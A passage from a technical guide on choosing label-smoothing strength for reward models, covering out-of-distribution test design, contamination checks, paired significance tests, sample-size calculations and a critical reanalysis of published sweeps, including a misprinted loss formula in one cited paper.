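The distribution of margins on the training pairs shows whether smoothing could have affected training. With ε = 0.01, the loss reduces margins only above 4.60. If only 3% of the training pairs ever exceeded that value, the run was almost the same as the one with ε = 0, and a gap in accuracy between them is probably noise. Each model's margin on every test pair is also worth saving, because the paired tests described below need it.

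### Choosing the OOD pairs

A value of ε that helps with unfamiliar prompts may not help with unfamiliar responses or annotators. Hong and colleagues separated the effects of prompts and responses. They started from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They trained on 51,200 prompts with two responses each, then built four test sets by independently keeping or changing the prompts and the models that wrote the responses. The new responses came from four language models outside the original pool.

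| Test set | Prompts | Response models | Llama-3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Training | Training | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Training | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Response-disjoint | Training | New | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New | 75.3% | 79.4% |

The figures are for reward models trained with the ordinary loss. Hong and colleagues report results on the last three sets as a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, and (1 + τ) / 2 converts it to pairwise accuracy when there are no ties. Across all four models they tested this way, new prompts alone caused a drop of less than one point. Changing the response models as well caused a further drop of 3.5 to 6.4 points. An OOD set with new prompts but familiar response models would have missed most of the drop.

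Their in-domain set reuses the training prompts. A normal ID test set uses held-out prompts from the same source, so it corresponds to their prompt-disjoint set. The scheme also doesn't test a change of annotators, because a single reward model, ArmoRM, labelled everything. To test that, a developer needs pairs labelled by people who didn't label the training data, such as the held-out annotator group in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, or pairs with a checkable answer.

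Public benchmarks change several of these things at once, so they show whether a disagreement exists but not which change is responsible. RM-Bench is useful for its split by difficulty, and RewardBench 2 for its previously unseen prompts, which Malik and colleagues collected from people. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from popular tests of language models. Each RewardBench 2 item has four responses, so a developer shouldn't average the benchmark's scores with pairwise accuracies. The developer can still compare two values of ε in the same way, because each item is either right or wrong.

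### Checking for overlap with the training data

Pairs in the OOD test set that also appear in the training data are not OOD, and they could bias the comparison between values of ε as well as raise every score. Models trained with little smoothing fit individual training pairs more closely, so the overlap would probably favour small values of ε and could hide a real disagreement between the ID and OOD results.

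Overlap is common in preference data. RewardBench's developers warned that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork training set might overlap with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found matches of more than seven consecutive words or word pieces for 673 RewardBench prompts. Another training set, Preference 700K, had matches for 800. Retraining on a cleaned version of the Skywork data raised the models' scores, which shows that overlap does not always inflate results. The cleaned set still had matches for 460 RewardBench prompts, though some of these matches may be stock phrases.

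Word matching needs a rule for such phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt if it fully matches a test prompt, or if the two share both a run of words and something specific, such as a quoted title or a named entity. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. Word matching can miss paraphrases. *RouteLLM* (2024) instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning, and discards test items whose similarity to any training item reaches 0.95. If the sweep has already run, dropping test items is the better choice, since removing training pairs would mean training every model again.

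Neither check covers the base language model's training data, which developers often can't inspect. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by using only benchmarks that came out at most a month before the base model. Another partial safeguard, from *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), is to build test pairs from the validation splits of existing datasets, since developers usually leave those splits out of training.

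### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p) / n). For an accuracy of 71% on 1,000 pairs, it is 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 74%. If we tested two models on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be 2.0 points.

Models in a sweep take the same test, so they can be compared more precisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between two models on each question, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Here each question is a preference pair, scored right or wrong, so the difference is zero unless exactly one model is right. If that happens on a share d of n pairs, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about √(d / n), which is 1.0 point when d = 10% and n = 1,000. A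 gap of 1.5 points is then 1.5 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

McNemar's test, from 1947, applies the same idea to counts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the model with ε = 0.1 is right on 57 that the model with ε = 0.01 gets wrong, and wrong on 42 that the other gets right. The test uses only these 99 pairs, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 99 would be like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time, so the gap of 1.5 points could easily be luck.

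Even on a large test, pairing the results by question can determine whether a difference is significant. Kübler and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that stores some intermediate results at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions, and exactly one version was right on 9.0% of them. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors from zero. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.44 points, and the drop would not be significant.

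Both formulas assume that pairs are independent. In most of Hong and colleagues' test sets, each prompt has four responses, which form six pairs that the reward model tends to get right or wrong together. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

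The paired bootstrap handles this score and more complicated ones. The developer draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and keeps all pairs belonging to each drawn prompt. The developer then computes every model's accuracy on this same sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the accuracy gaps between two models forms a confidence interval. For a score that averages categories, like RewardBench's, the developer draws prompts separately within each category. The developer can also count how often each value of ε scores highest. If 0.1 scores highest in 40% of the repetitions and 0.05 in 35%, the test doesn't establish which is better.

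### How many pairs the test needs

At the 5% significance level, the smallest gap δ that a test can detect with 80% power (four times out of five) is about 2.8 × √(d / n). Solving for n gives n = 7.85 × d / δ², so detecting a gap of 1.5 points when d = 10% takes about 3,500 pairs. The table shows the detectable gap in points for some of the test sets mentioned earlier.

| Test pairs | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
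|---|---|---|---|
| 358 (RewardBench, Chat) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 (about all of RewardBench) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 8,000 (Unified-Feedback test set) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Results by category can reveal patterns, but small categories have too few items to confirm most differences. For this reason, *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with about 26 test items per language, does not rank systems within a language. At its stricter 1% significance level, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need to be 34 points apart.

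Wrong labels in the test set raise the number of pairs needed. If a share η of the test labels is wrong at random, a true gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, while d stays the same. With one label in six wrong, as the agreement among OpenAI's labellers suggested, a true gap of 1.5 points appears as 1.0 and takes about 7,900 pairs to detect. With one in four wrong, it appears as 0.75 and takes about 14,000. Since ID test pairs usually have more wrong labels than benchmark pairs, a sweep may detect the OOD gap but miss the ID gap.

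A developer who has to pay for new labels can save most of the cost by labelling only the pairs that two models rank differently. Kübler and colleagues show that removing the items on which two models agree leaves the power of the comparison unchanged. Two reward models can score 3,500 unlabelled pairs at little expense, and if they rank 350 of them differently, people need to label only those 350 to learn which model is better. These labels give the difference between the models' accuracies, but not the accuracy of either model.

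### Why seeds add to the error

McNemar's test and the bootstrap over prompts compare two particular trained models. A significant result means that one model is better than the other on pairs of this kind. It doesn't establish that ε caused the difference, because retraining with the same two values of ε might reverse the order.

Suppose the gap between two values of ε varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the limited number of test pairs adds a standard error of 1.0. With one seed, the combined error is √(1.0² + 0.8²), or about 1.3 points. Averaging over four seeds halves the seed part to 0.4 and brings the total to about 1.1. More seeds would hardly help after that, and reducing the error further would take more test pairs. With 10,000 test pairs, the pairs contribute only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the error in a single-seed comparison comes from seed variation.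 *PolyRoute* therefore advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to use both several training seeds and the paired bootstrap.

### Why the best of several values looks too good

The highest of several noisy scores is partly high by luck. Suppose seven equally accurate models are tested on 1,000 pairs, with d = 10% for any two of them. The gap between two models then has a standard error of 1.0 point, so each model's independent noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The highest of seven such scores lies on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, or about one point above the model's true accuracy. The expected gap between the best and worst scores is 1.9 points, even though ε has no effect in this example. Choosing among ten checkpoints per run as well gives 70 candidates and could inflate the top score by 1.7 points on average, though the real figure would be smaller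 because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise.

Testing every value of ε against every other can produce false differences. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Seven values of ε make 21 pairs. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all and only then comparing pairs, with a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence for each difference when there are more comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction and computes clustered standard errors and statistical power.

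Even with a correction to protect against false differences, the winner's score still partly reflects luck. To remove that luck, the developer needs two separate sets of test pairs, each containing both ID and OOD pairs. The developer uses the selection set to compare values of ε and checkpoints, and leaves the report set untouched until those choices are final. Wang and colleagues instead used RewardBench both to choose ε = 0.1 and to report GRAM's results.

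On the report set, two comparisons replace the 21. The developer takes the smoothing value that was best on the ID selection pairs and the one that was best on the OOD selection pairs, then compares them on fresh ID pairs and again on fresh OOD pairs. The disagreement is real if each value is more accurate on the kind of data it was selected on, by more than the combined error from pairs and seeds.

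The split should keep all pairs with the same prompt together, or the report set will contain near-copies of pairs that influenced the choice. Splitting also reduces statistical power. Half of RewardBench is about 1,500 pairs, which raises the detectable gap at d = 10% from 1.6 to 2.3 points. Using one benchmark for selection and another for the report avoids this loss and makes the test stricter, because the chosen value has to work on a kind of data that wasn't used to choose it.

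## What published sweeps and comparisons show

The GRAM sweep appears to be the only published one that varies ε for a reward model and reports both ID and OOD accuracy. Other researchers have trained one model with smoothing and one without, which can show whether a particular amount of smoothing helps but not which amount is best. All of these experiments report one accuracy per setting rather than results for several seeds, so the differences between settings reflect both ε and random variation in training.

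### The GRAM sweep

Wang and colleagues trained GRAM, a generative reward model, in two stages on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The model first learned to write both responses to a prompt without seeing which one people preferred. It then learned to name the better response, and label smoothing applied only to this second stage.

ID accuracy peaked at 71.9% near ε = 0.01. RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% at ε = 0.1 and was lower at 0.01, though the text doesn't include the size of the drop. Both accuracies fell above 0.1. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1, which they described as a balance between ID and OOD performance. In their main results, the eight-billion-parameter model trained with this value again scores 85.1% on RewardBench. It scores 70.4% on the ID pairs, about 1.5 points below the peak near 0.01.

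The paper's two descriptions of the in-distribution (ID) curve appear to conflict. One sentence says accuracy improves as ε goes from 0 to 0.1 and then declines slightly, while the next puts the best result near 0.01. The main results support 0.01, because if it were a misprint for 0.1, the ID accuracy reported there should match the curve's peak, as the RewardBench accuracy matches its own peak. Instead, it is 1.5 points lower. The two sentences are compatible if the first means only that smoothing up to 0.1 did better than no smoothing.

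The evidence for an ID peak at 0.01 is weak. Wang and colleagues describe their ID test set as 1,000 pairs, so a gap of 1.5 points is 15 correct answers. In the previous section's McNemar example, which had the same gap and number of pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the two models ranked fewer than 6% of the pairs differently. The 71.9% is also the highest of several scores, so part of it is probably luck.

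Wang and colleagues measured the RewardBench peak on about 3,000 pairs, which they used both to choose ε and to report GRAM's accuracy. If five equally good models disagreed with one another on 10% of these pairs, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about half a point on average. An error of that size hardly affects their main claim, because GRAM beat an ordinary generative model by 5.1 points. It matters more when comparing neighbouring values of ε, whose true accuracies may differ by no more than half a point.

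### Smaller generative models

Wang and colleagues also trained three-billion-parameter models with and without smoothing. They compared their version, which gives all of ε to the other label, with "vanilla" smoothing, which most likely spreads ε over the whole vocabulary. The plain generative model in the table skips GRAM's first training stage.

| Three-billion-parameter model | Smoothing | ID accuracy | RewardBench |
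|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM | Vanilla | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM | Their own | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Plain generative | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Plain generative | Vanilla | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Plain generative | Their own | 66.7% | 80.2% |

Their own version improved both models on both test sets, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. ID and OOD accuracy agree in these results, but that doesn't contradict the larger model's sweep, where the disagreement was between 0.01 and 0.1. Comparing 0.1 only with no smoothing can't show that disagreement, because 0.1 may beat no smoothing on ID pairs and still be too strong for the best ID accuracy.

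Whether the gains exceed chance depends on how often the smoothed and unsmoothed models rank pairs differently. For GRAM, if they differ on 10% of the pairs, the in-distribution gain is 2.2 standard errors and the RewardBench gain is about 2.6. If they differ on 20%, neither gain is statistically significant.

Accuracy changes of about a point in either direction are weak evidence about ε, because changes of that size appear even with vanilla smoothing, which probably does little to limit the margin. In the table, vanilla smoothing raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. In the plain eight-billion-parameter model, it raised ID accuracy from 66.8% to 67.9% and RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7%, but lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 80.3% to 79.5%.

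An average can also hide larger changes that cancel out. In the plain three-billion-parameter model, vanilla smoothing raised the RewardBench average by only 0.2 points, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points in Chat and rose by 2.8 in Safety.

Other changes to training can also move ID and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues froze the embedding parameters in the plain generative models. At eight billion parameters, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 82.6% but lowered ID accuracy from 66.8% to 65.4%. At three billion, it lowered RewardBench accuracy from 78.8% to 76.8% and ID accuracy from 65.3% to 63.7%. A disagreement found at one model size may therefore not appear at another. The GRAM sweep used the larger model, and no equivalent sweep has been published for the smaller one.

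### Earlier results on discriminative models

In the earliest research, which was on discriminative models, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on only the tenth of the Anthropic pairs with the widest average margins. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, and they concluded that the model had been learning superficial patterns. Softened labels kept the training loss away from zero and substantially improved performance on the validation pairs. This was an ID gain, because the validation pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. The setting was also unusual, since people wouldn't normally train on just the easiest tenth of a dataset.

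Yang and colleagues used label smoothing from that work as one of several baselines for their own method, and published their results in 2024, a year before GRAM. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their appendix gives the smoothing strength as 0.1. Their OOD tests were RewardBench, HHH-Alignment, and a set of human preferences between answers to questions from MT-Bench, a test for chat models.

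For Gemma 2B, they report all four accuracies:

| Training pairs | Test set | No smoothing | ε = 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 72.1% | 71.5% | −0.6 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 72.1% | −1.3 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 71.2% | 0.0 |
| 400,000 | RewardBench | 68.2% | 70.6% | +2.4 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 68.8% | 68.5% | −0.3 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 68.8% | −1.5 |
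| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.9% | +2.8 |
| 40,000 | RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | −3.4 |

With 400,000 pairs, smoothing lowered accuracy on Unified-Feedback, the ID set, and raised it on RewardBench. This matches the GRAM pattern, in which more smoothing lowers ID accuracy somewhat and improves OOD accuracy. On the other two OOD sets, however, accuracy fell (HHH-Alignment) or stayed the same (MT-Bench). With 40,000 pairs, smoothing lowered RewardBench accuracy and raised MT-Bench accuracy, by about three points each, so the decision to use smoothing on the smaller dataset would depend on which of the two was the only OOD test.

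Several of these changes are too small to interpret. The ID test has 8,000 pairs, so it can detect a gap of about one point if two models rank 10% of the pairs differently. Both ID changes are smaller than that. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so a change of 1.3 points is roughly three answers.

### One category behind the RewardBench gains

For Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues give only RewardBench results. Smoothing left the average at 76.3% with 400,000 training pairs and raised it from 68.2% to 72.1% with 40,000. The breakdown by category gives a different picture of both models. Each figure below is the change, in points, from no smoothing to ε = 0.1:

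| Model and training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Average without Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +12.1 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | −4.2 | +1.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | +0.6 | −2.6 | −0.9 | +2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | +4.4 | −3.6 | −7.2 | +21.8 | +3.9 | −2.1 |

Both gains in the average came from Reasoning. Without that category, the average fell in all four comparisons, as did Safety accuracy. These results are evidence against using ε = 0.1 for a reward model that will judge everyday conversation or refusals, but two of the four comparisons are strong evidence for using it in one that will judge mathematics and code.

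A gain of 21.8 points on 1,431 pairs is far too large to come from chance in the choice of test pairs, but chance variation in training is harder to rule out. The eight kinds of Mistral reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on 40,000 pairs ranged from 43.6% to 82.5% on Reasoning, so accuracy in this category depends heavily on how the model is trained.

Another of their baselines allows a rough check on whether narrower margins caused the gains. It used a loss that requires a wider gap between the two scores, the opposite of smoothing. If narrower margins improve Reasoning accuracy, this loss should reduce it. With Mistral it did, by 4.7 points with 400,000 pairs and by 14.3 with 40,000. With Gemma it raised Reasoning accuracy by 7.2 and 7.9 points, so only the Mistral results fit a real effect of the margin.

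### An error in the printed loss

The smoothed loss printed in Yang and colleagues' appendix raises a further doubt about these results. For one pair with margin Δ, it is

−[(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(Δ)] = −(1 − 2ε) log σ(Δ)

Both terms contain the same margin, so they combine into the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant (0.8 at ε = 0.1). This loss does not limit the margin. The constant would make little difference to training, because Yang and colleagues used a version of Adam, which cancels most of its effect.

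Wang, Zheng and colleagues print the correct form, in which the second term contains 1 − σ(Δ) and has the same sign as the first. Getting from the printed formula to the correct one takes two changes:

| Change to the printed formula | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary loss, multiplied by 1 − 2ε |
| Sign of the second term only | Ordinary loss |
| Margin in the second term only | Robust DPO loss, multiplied by 1 − 2ε |
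| Both | Label smoothing |

This is most likely a misprint, since researchers often write the formula separately from the code. But if the code followed the printed version, the "smoothed" and unsmoothed models would have trained on practically the same loss, and all the differences in the two tables would be chance variation between runs. Two runs of the same method could then differ by 3.9 points on RewardBench and by 21.8 on Reasoning.

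Anyone who copies the formula can use the one-pair test described earlier to catch the problem. At a margin of 2 and a setting of 0.1, the printed formula gives 0.102, whereas label smoothing gives 0.327.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a later paper, probably adds no new evidence on label smoothing to the Gemma results. It compares a new kind of reward model with several baselines, including label smoothing, using the same base model, training set and test sets as Yang and colleagues. All six of its accuracies for label smoothing match theirs to the decimal place. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the figures are probably copied.

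Accuracies from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same dataset. Yang and colleagues' unsmoothed Gemma model scored 72.1% on Unified-Feedback, while the discriminative model in the GRAM experiments, which had four times as many parameters, scored 69.3%. The two teams used different numbers of test pairs and different training methods. Only the accuracy changes within each paper are useful evidence about smoothing.

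### Smoothing before fine-tuning on human choices

Ma and colleagues used smoothing earlier in training. Their music reward model learned first from AI-labelled pairs and then from a much smaller human-labelled set. They smoothed the labels in the first stage, using a setting equivalent to ε = 0.1. Afterwards they tested the model on 500 human-labelled pairs for both musicality and alignment, meaning how well the music follows the instructions.

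| Training | Musicality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| AI-labelled pairs first, no smoothing | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| AI-labelled pairs first, ε = 0.1 | 77.8% | 74.0% |

Without smoothing, the first stage added almost nothing to musicality accuracy and 1.7 points to alignment accuracy. The final model was 2.6 points more accurate on musicality and 3.0 points more accurate on alignment with smoothing than without it. On 500 pairs, that is 13 and 15 more pairs ranked correctly. If the two final models rank 10% of the pairs differently, these gains are 1.8 and 2.1 standard errors.

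The two runs also differed in length. Ma and colleagues trained the unsmoothed model until it converged, after about 14,000 steps, but stopped the smoothed one after 1.5 passes over the data. Their description of the final model lists this stage as 2,000 steps, so the unsmoothed run was about seven times as long. Some of the gain could therefore come from stopping early.

The smoothed and unsmoothed runs may also have used different amounts of data. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues varied the number of AI-labelled pairs with smoothing on. The run with 64,000 pairs reached exactly the 77.8% and 74.0% in the table, which suggests it is the same model. With all 110,000 pairs, the smoothed model reached 76.1% and 73.5%. If the unsmoothed run used the full set, the gains from smoothing on equal data would be 0.9 and 2.5 points.

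Smoothing improved accuracy only after the second stage, fine-tuning on human choices. Before that stage, the unsmoothed model scored 71.0% on musicality and 71.8% on alignment, and the smoothed model scored 70.8% and 71.4%. The test pairs are OOD for the first stage, which trains on AI-labelled pairs, but ID for the second, which trains on pairs from the same human-labelled collection as the test pairs. The final model's gain is therefore not clear evidence that smoothing improves OOD accuracy.

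Smoothing made the stopping point of the first stage matter less on the 500 human-labelled pairs, but not on Music Arena. Long training also hurt results on PAM, a set of music clips with quality ratings. Because of the results on Music Arena and PAM, Ma and colleagues kept the early stopping point even with smoothing.

### The direction of change across experiments

The table below lists the changes in accuracy, in points. Each row compares no smoothing with ε = 0.1, except the row for the larger GRAM model, which compares 0.01 with 0.1. The first four rows come from Yang and colleagues, the next three from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Ma and colleagues. A dash marks a comparison with no published result. The table leaves out vanilla smoothing because its ε is probably close to zero.

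| Model | Training pairs | ID | RewardBench | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, Gemma 2B | 40,000 | −0.3 | −3.4 | HHH-Alignment −1.5, MT-Bench +2.8 |
| Discriminative, Gemma 2B | 400,000 | −0.6 | +2.4 | HHH-Alignment −1.3, MT-Bench 0.0 |
| Discriminative, Mistral 7B | 40,000 | – | +3.9 | – |
| Discriminative, Mistral 7B | 400,000 | – | 0.0 | – |
| Generative, Llama 3B | 400,000 | +1.4 | +1.4 | – |
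| Generative, GRAM 3B | 400,000 | +2.2 | +1.5 | – |
| Generative, GRAM 8B (0.01 to 0.1) | 400,000 | −1.5 | Up | – |
| Discriminative, music | 64,000 or more | – | – | Human-labelled pairs +2.6 and +3.0 |

Compared with no smoothing, ε = 0.1 raised ID accuracy in both generative models and lowered it slightly in both discriminative ones. Model type may not explain this difference, because the two groups also differ in base model, ID test size and training length. With 400,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues' settings imply 50,000 updates of the added weights, while the plain Llama model received about 1,600. None of these experiments isolated the effect of model type, which would require training both kinds on the same pairs with the same values of ε.

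The amount of training data has no consistent effect on whether label smoothing helps. Smoothing lowered Gemma's RewardBench score with 40,000 training pairs and raised it with 400,000. It raised Mistral's score with 40,000 pairs but not with 400,000. A developer with a small dataset can't infer from these results whether to smooth more or less.

The best ε appears to differ between ID and OOD accuracy in two rows, Gemma 2B with 400,000 pairs and the larger GRAM model. In both, RewardBench accuracy was higher and ID accuracy was lower with more smoothing. However, the ID differences could be due to chance, and the Gemma gain on RewardBench came from a single category. The results justify including both 0.01 and 0.1 in a sweep, but they can't be used to predict which will give higher accuracy on a new dataset. They also give a reason to keep the OOD test sets separate instead of averaging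 them, since the same change in ε raised accuracy on one and lowered it on another.

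## Why the two best values can differ

In the published results where the best values of ε for ID and OOD accuracy appear to differ, the OOD value is higher. If the difference persists in a well-designed sweep, its cause matters, because a model that has learned its annotators' habits needs a different remedy from one that has too little data. No published experiment has found the cause of such a difference. Researchers have tested parts of several explanations, some on reward models and others only on image classifiers, and each explanation has implications that a developer can check.

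### Annotators shared by the training and test pairs

The same annotators usually label the training pairs and the ID test pairs, so both sets reflect the same mistakes and tastes. A model that learns them becomes more accurate on the ID test but not elsewhere. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, reward models were 2.8 percentage points more accurate on annotators whose labels were in the training data than on new ones.

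Mistakes in the test labels can favour one value of ε over another only if they are predictable. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect model then scores 75%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A model that finds the better response 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, and one that finds it 80% of the time scores 65%. Random mistakes lower the maximum score and halve the gaps between models, but they can't put a worse model ahead except by luck. If the 25% are instead all pairs on which the annotators wrongly chose the longer response, a model that has learned this habit could score 100% while preferring the better response on only 75% of pairs, which would put it ahead of a perfect model's 75% score.

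A score above the ceiling would therefore be a sign of learned habits, but the ceiling is easy to underestimate. Ma and colleagues had annotators relabel all 500 of their music test pairs, and the new labels matched the old ones on about 75%. They took the closeness of this figure to their model's 78% accuracy on musicality as support for the benchmark. By the earlier formula for agreement, however, 75% implies that each annotator finds the better clip about 85% of the time. A perfect model would then score about 85%, so by this estimate 78% is below the ceiling and is not a sign of learned habits.

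When Ma and colleagues asked which music clip sounded better and which followed the instructions more closely, the AI annotator habitually gave the same answer to both questions. It did so on 91% of pairs, compared with about 82% for people. A reward model trained on the AI's labels can therefore gain accuracy on held-out AI-labelled pairs by treating good sound as evidence of following instructions, but lose accuracy on human-labelled pairs. During training without smoothing, the loss on the AI-labelled validation pairs (the ID loss) stayed stable while the loss on the human-labelled pairs rose, so a developer watching only the ID loss would have missed the problem.

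Reward models trained on human and synthetic text preferences show the same weakness. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small "teacher" reward model on one dataset and used its predictions as labels for a larger "student". They then tested both on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness. One student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.33 points on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but scored 2.61 points lower than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than ones and zeros, so softened targets alone did not prevent the failure.

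These experiments show that reward models learn source-specific patterns, but none varies ε. Such patterns would favour a small ε on the ID test only if smoothing hindered learning them more than it hindered learning real quality. This is plausible if models learn the patterns late in training, after fitting the easy pairs, but it remains a conjecture.

To find out why the smaller ε is more accurate on the in-distribution test set, a developer can have new annotators relabel the test pairs on which the two candidate models disagree. If the smaller ε's lead disappears under the new labels, it came from the original annotators' habits; if it remains, it came from the prompts or the responses.

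### The best ε for a single recorded choice

A second explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance when data is limited. Huang and colleagues worked out the best trade-off for one pair in their Theorem 3.1.

Let q be the share of people who prefer response A. The ideal training target for A is then q. A single recorded choice sets the target at 1 − ε with probability q and at ε otherwise. The expected squared error of the target is

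q(1 − ε − q)² + (1 − q)(ε − q)²

The error in the gradient is proportional to the error in the target, so the same ε minimises both. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives ε = 2q(1 − q), the formula mentioned earlier.

The theorem also covers a stricter measure of error that counts all inexact targets as equally bad. The best value of ε is then min(q, 1 − q), the smaller of the two shares. This value makes the target exactly right whenever the annotator makes the majority choice, and no other value ever makes it exactly right, except when the split is even.

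For a pair on which 73% of people agree, the formulas give 0.39 and 0.27:

| ε | Expected squared error at q = 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 |
| 0.27 | 0.057 |
| 0.39 | 0.042 |

By this measure, ε = 0.1 leaves about two thirds of the original error. Yet in the GRAM sweep, both accuracies dropped when ε rose above 0.1. Easy pairs in the dataset don't explain the difference. With one ε for all pairs, the value that minimizes squared error is the average of 2q(1 − q). If people agree 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half, that average is still 0.29.

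### Why sweeps settle on smaller values

The theorem treats each recorded choice as if it were the model's only training data. In practice, a reward model trains on many similar pairs, and the random variation in the recorded choices partly averages out. The bias from smoothing doesn't average out, because smoothing moves every target towards one half.

The calculation extends easily to this case. Suppose the model's answer for a pair rests on n independent choices about pairs of the same kind, all with the same q. The variance falls by a factor of n and the bias stays the same, so the best value becomes

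ε = 2q(1 − q) / (n(2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q))

With n = 1 this is Huang and colleagues' result. With q = 0.73 and larger n, it falls quickly:

| Choices behind each answer (n) | Best ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

The last rows are in the range where sweeps find the best ε. The formula also suggests why the best ε might differ between ID and OOD data. An OOD test pair resembles fewer training pairs than an ID pair does, so its n is smaller and its best ε is larger. This matches the direction of the GRAM results.

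This explanation has a serious gap. The formula minimises the error in the predicted probability, but pairwise accuracy depends only on the ranking, which smoothing an average of votes doesn't change. The formula therefore predicts different best values for measures that depend on confidence, such as cross-entropy, but no difference in accuracy. Real networks don't simply average similar pairs, so smoothing could still change their accuracy, but then the formula no longer gives the best ε.

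Huang and colleagues' own check has the same limit. They trained logistic regression models, which are simple classifiers with one weight per input, on artificial data with few examples per weight (50 examples for 20 weights, 1,000 for 200, and 1,000 for 500). Setting ε to min(q, 1 − q) for each example gave a lower average test loss than 2q(1 − q) or no smoothing, but 2q(1 − q) gave the most consistent loss. They measured loss rather than accuracy, and they used the true q of every example, which is unknown for real preferences.

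If limited data causes the disagreement, more data should shrink it. A developer can repeat the sweep on a quarter of the training pairs and then on half, and see whether both best values fall as the data grows. Another check, which takes less compute, is to train two models on separate halves of the data at each of the two best values of ε and count the OOD pairs they rank differently. If smoothing helps by reducing variance, the two models should agree more often at the larger ε. Existing comparisons between 40,000 and 400,000 training pairs show no consistent pattern, but they include only one non-zero ε.

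### Older theories of smoothing and wrong labels

Studies of image classifiers between 2020 and 2022 directly examined how much smoothing suits a given rate of wrong labels. Their answers conflict because of differences in how much the models memorise.

In *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) assumed that a network memorises every training label and predicts it with probability 1 − ε. If a fraction *a* of the training labels is correct and all the test labels are correct, the test loss is lowest when ε = 1 − *a*. If the test labels are also wrong at the same rate, independently of the training labels, the memorised label matches the test label less often, and the best ε rises to 2*a*(1 − *a*). With 25% wrong labels, the two values are 0.25 and 0.375.

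Chen and colleagues' theory predicts a larger best ε on ID pairs than on benchmarks such as RewardBench, because ID tests usually contain more labelling mistakes. The GRAM result is the reverse. But the prediction assumes that the test mistakes are independent of the training mistakes. If annotators repeat the same mistakes in both sets, a memorised label always matches the ID test label, so the best ε is zero on the ID test but still 0.25 on a clean OOD test. The theory can therefore predict a larger best ε on either test, depending on whether the annotators' mistakes are random or habitual. It applies only to the loss, not to accuracy.

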